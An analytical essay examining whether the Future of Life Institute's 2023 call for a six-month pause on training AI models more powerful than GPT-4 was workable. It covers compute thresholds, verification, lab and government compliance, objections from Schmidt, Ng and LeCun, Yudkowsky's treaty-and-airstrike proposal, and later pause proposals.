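Someone who shares all of FLI's fears can still think its pause would have failed. For it to work, roughly five things had to be true:

1. Someone could say which training runs were over the limit.
2. Outsiders could tell if a lab broke it.
3. The few labs able to train such models would stop, or governments would make them.
4. Six months was long enough for the work FLI wanted done.
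5. Some of the benefit would survive once training resumed.

### Drawing the line at GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute described the pause's limit in three different ways. Its letter called for a halt to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4. In its FAQ, the institute wrote of models "larger" than GPT-4, then suggested a threshold on the total computation in a training run, which it called "a good proxy" for power.

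Computation is the easiest of these to count. A common approximation for language models is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

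6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

OpenAI did not publish the figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates it at about 2 × 10^25. The imaginary model would use about 60% of that, so its developer could go ahead.

Now suppose the developer has found a training method that gets the same ability from half the computation. The model would perform like one trained the old way with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than GPT-4's estimated total. The developer would have respected a limit on computation and still built something more powerful than GPT-4. Better data can have a similar effect. This illustration doesn't come from the podcast's hosts, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected roughly this kind of progress. According to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing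 Models* (2023), he thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways".

In FLI's defence, a crude limit has much less time to go wrong in six months than in ten years. FLI could also have picked a round number, as policymakers did later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" above 10^25. But FLI had not set a number, and only OpenAI knew how much computation GPT-4 had taken.

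### Who would notice and who would obey

The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but its letter did not explain how anyone would verify it. Six months later, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, partly answered that question in an interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Training the largest models takes huge collections of GPUs, specialised chips that few companies make, and the sites use megawatts of power. "You can detect it from space," he said. He also wanted chip sellers to check who their big buyers were.

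This would find the buildings, but it would not show whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering ChatGPT's users, which FLI's pause allowed. Inspectors would need access to the machines or the company's records, and no such inspectors existed in March 2023. Tegmark also expected large sites to matter less over time. Because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, he thought developers would eventually match GPT-4 with far less hardware, which he compared to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase.

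Cruder methods might have been enough for a six-month pause at a handful of companies. A large training run takes months and involves many employees, some of whom would probably have talked. A much better model released soon after the pause would also have looked suspicious.

Getting the labs to stop was harder. FLI believed that they wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, so a joint commitment would free them all from that pressure at once. Yoshua Bengio saw the same pressure and in May 2023 called the race "a vicious circle", according to Fortune (2023). This pressure explains why a pause would need every lab to take part and why no lab would stop first.

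Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he would not comply and preferred regulation, Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. Pichai and Bill Gates thought a pause would be nearly impossible to enforce without governments, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's fallback was a government moratorium, which would probably have required new laws. The following September, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained to the institute that "No new laws have passed", on this or anything else in the letter.

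Andrew Ng, who teaches and invests in AI, did not want governments to impose a pause. He and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued against the letter in an online conversation, and Ng summarised their case in his newsletter, The Batch (*AI Startups Face Compute Shortage, Detecting Generated Text, Italy Bans ChatGPT*). They thought the letter's fears were sensational and a pause was "unworkable" without government intervention, which would do even more damage to competition and innovation.

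Governments can at least act against individual AI products. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy and the protection of children, and gave OpenAI 20 days to respond with a plan. More recently Shapira, a commentator who fears an AI catastrophe, welcomed a US government ban on Anthropic's model Fable as proof "that we can actually pause AI", although he thought the reasons for it were foolish. A halt to training demands much more, because it has to cover several companies and work that the public can't see.

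### Schmidt and China

In episode 118, the hosts covered an objection from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who told the *Australian Financial Review* in April 2023 that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". His argument holds only if Chinese labs would continue while American ones stopped, six months would be long enough for the Chinese labs to make significant gains, and the harm from those gains would outweigh any safety benefit of the pause.

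The premise that Chinese labs would carry on is plausible. FLI wanted "all key actors" to take part but had no obvious way to bring in Chinese companies. Schmidt thought Western governments were already too slow. "China is very smart, they know what they are doing," he said, according to ForkLog. Tegmark answered that the Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the American government had, and would not let one of them build something capable of overthrowing it. The draft Chinese rules in episode 119 give him some support, but they covered services offered to the public, and China was not proposing to halt training.

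FLI replied more convincingly that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Prakash noted that Baidu lost $3 billion in market value in March when the launch of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, disappointed investors. Baidu might have narrowed the gap in six months, but it would hardly have closed it. The objection that rivals would catch up is much stronger if the labs would have had to stay paused until FLI's safety protocols were ready, as the letter's own reasoning required.

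Schmidt himself weakened the remaining premise by saying that the concerns about AI "could be understated" and that he feared a race to the bottom in which companies release products without knowing what they are doing. If he was right, the safety at stake mattered a good deal. He wanted the industry to agree on guardrails voluntarily, because he thought few people in government understood the technology and a government response "would be clumsy". But competition gives companies the same reason to skimp on voluntary guardrails as to refuse a pause.

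Schmidt later accepted that stopping might be necessary. In December 2024, he said that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, "we need to seriously think about unplugging" them (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). Unplugging them could benefit China too, if it kept its own systems running.

### What six months could buy

FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming most of the work. This is good evidence that a short pause can achieve something. But most of the biologists were academics who depended on public grants, and they had a fairly clear idea of the rule they needed,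 which was to keep the organisms in the laboratory. The AI companies had products to sell, and nobody had an equivalent rule for them to follow.

Six months was a reasonable time for testing one model. Altman said that OpenAI spent longer than that after training GPT-4 studying it and reducing its risks before releasing it. Lawmaking takes longer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom FLI consulted on the letter, wanted a pause so that "regulation can catch up" (quoted in Sharma, 2025). A six-month pause that began in March 2023 would have ended in September, before the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and before the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024.

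Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted something far more drastic than a six-month pause, thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. Ng and LeCun also thought six months would achieve little, but because they believed human-level AI was decades away.

Ng and LeCun also complained that a pause would slow valuable innovations. Both complaints can be true if useful products arrive every few months while the danger is decades off, so their case depends heavily on that forecast. The forecast did not hold up well, because models improved very quickly over the next three years. FLI's pause also would not have affected ChatGPT. The public would have waited longer for its successors, which is a real loss, but a smaller one than losing the products Ng praised.

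What happens when training resumes depends on how fast computing power grows. If the computation a lab can afford grows fourfold every year (again, this example is not from the hosts), it doubles in six months. A lab that could afford 2 × 10^25 operations in March could afford 4 × 10^25 in September.

If the lab kept buying chips during the pause, its first run afterwards could be twice as large as the one it had put off, the same size as the run it could have started in September without a pause. The lab would have skipped one model without delaying the next. That could make things slightly worse, because its researchers would face a bigger jump without having studied the model in between.

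The lab would need the chips to arrive. The Batch reported that April that Nvidia typically took months to deliver them, that Microsoft was rationing them internally, and that OpenAI had slowed its development because it lacked them. A six-month pause would have given suppliers time to catch up. If the prospect of regulation had instead led investors to cut their orders, the delay would have lasted longer. Otherwise, nearly all the lasting benefit would have had to come from the safety rules, and six months was too short to write most of them.

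### The call to bomb data centres

The notes for episode 118 of Last Week in AI list a story titled "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI". The expert was Yudkowsky, and the source was his 29 March article in TIME.

He did propose airstrikes, but only as the last resort in a plan that consisted mostly of laws and treaties. Governments would ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. They would close the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on training computation that they would lower as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the international agreement was building a large GPU cluster, he wanted other states to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and to fear a violation of the moratorium more than a war.

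Someone who saw only the headline could easily think he wanted people to start bombing existing data centres. The Futurism article does quote the condition about countries outside the agreement, but it also says, in the reporter's words, that he wanted to end AI "militantly" and "by any means necessary". In one respect the article made him sound milder than he was, because it left out his view that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

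Yudkowsky answered his critics on 30 and 31 March, two weeks before the episode. He said he meant lawful force by states. The nuclear risk, he said, was that the other country might retaliate, and he was not calling for the allies to use nuclear weapons first. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed the agreement would be extraordinary, and he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

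His proposal is a more complete design for a pause than FLI's. The falling ceiling compensates for more efficient training, tracking GPUs makes cheating easier to spot, and having no end date avoids the problem of what happens in the seventh month. But it carries a real chance of war, a risk worth taking only for someone who shares something like his near-certainty that superhuman AI, built by anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Even so, he called FLI's six months "better than no moratorium".

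### What the labs did

At an MIT event on 13 April, Altman agreed with parts of the letter but said it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Insider. An earlier version of the letter had apparently claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, won't for some time," Altman said, and called the claim "sort of silly".

If that was true, OpenAI may already have been meeting the letter's terms without having agreed to them, though outsiders had only Altman's word for it. He also said that OpenAI was developing additions to GPT-4 that raised safety issues, and the letter did not clearly cover those. OpenAI released nothing called GPT-5 until August 2025, but its models improved a good deal in the meantime. By June 2023, the new Google DeepMind team was also developing Gemini, a rival to GPT-4, according to The Decoder (2023).

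No leading lab announced a pause. A year after the letter, Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wrote that the companies had "if anything" sped up and were making vast investments in infrastructure for still larger models. By then, Musk had started his own AI company.

Tegmark nevertheless called the letter a success. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti in September 2023. He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. As evidence, he pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

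This was a convenient claim once the pause had failed to happen, but FLI was already writing about channelling political will on 31 March, which gives it some support. It is harder to say how much credit the letter deserves for what governments did next. Aguirre lists Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit. But the EU had proposed its Act two years before the letter, and ChatGPT would have got politicians' attention anyway.

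By September Tegmark wanted an AI equivalent of the FDA, the American drug regulator. Companies would have to convince experts that a system was safe before selling it, however long that took. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number of months, but it leaves the hardest part to the regulator, which would need a safety test that nobody had yet devised.

### Pauses proposed since

Later campaigners mostly dropped the six-month limit. About nine months after the letter, a representative of the campaign group PauseAI told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the group was not necessarily asking for a six-month pause. FLI's October 2025 statement, which The Artificial Intelligence Show presented as a call to pause developing superintelligence, has no time limit. But "superintelligence" is harder to define than "more powerful than GPT-4", and a lab can't be sure before training a model whether it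 will be superintelligent.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared in 2026, and some people called it the new pause letter, according to The AI Daily Brief. The programme also quoted Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who did not know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary but thought it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for doing it. Ball's position is more modest than FLI's was in 2023. It is also more practical, because much of what a pause requires takes longer than six months to build.

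Kurenkov and Harris have kept discussing AI safety but given little sign of what they think about a pause. In Last Week in AI's *#170* (June 2024), they read out a listener's review asking for less "AI doom". Kurenkov replied that they didn't discuss doom that much, and that everyone should care about alignment and safety, even people who don't worry about extinction. Someone with that view could either support or oppose a pause.

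FLI's superintelligence statement came out while Harris was away from the podcast. Guests co-hosted every episode recorded from early October to late November 2025, according to Last Week in AI (2025), and no episode notes from October to December name the statement. The notes for 31 October list an untitled policy item of about six and a half minutes, but its subject is unknown. Harris was back by 12 December, when the hosts spent about three minutes on a paper that forecast AI progress if the growth of computing power slowed. He has also discussed the difficulty of US–China coordination on AI oversight in *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, as a guest on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Both subjects bear directly on whether a pause could work, but neither discussion shows what he thought of the letter in March 2023.
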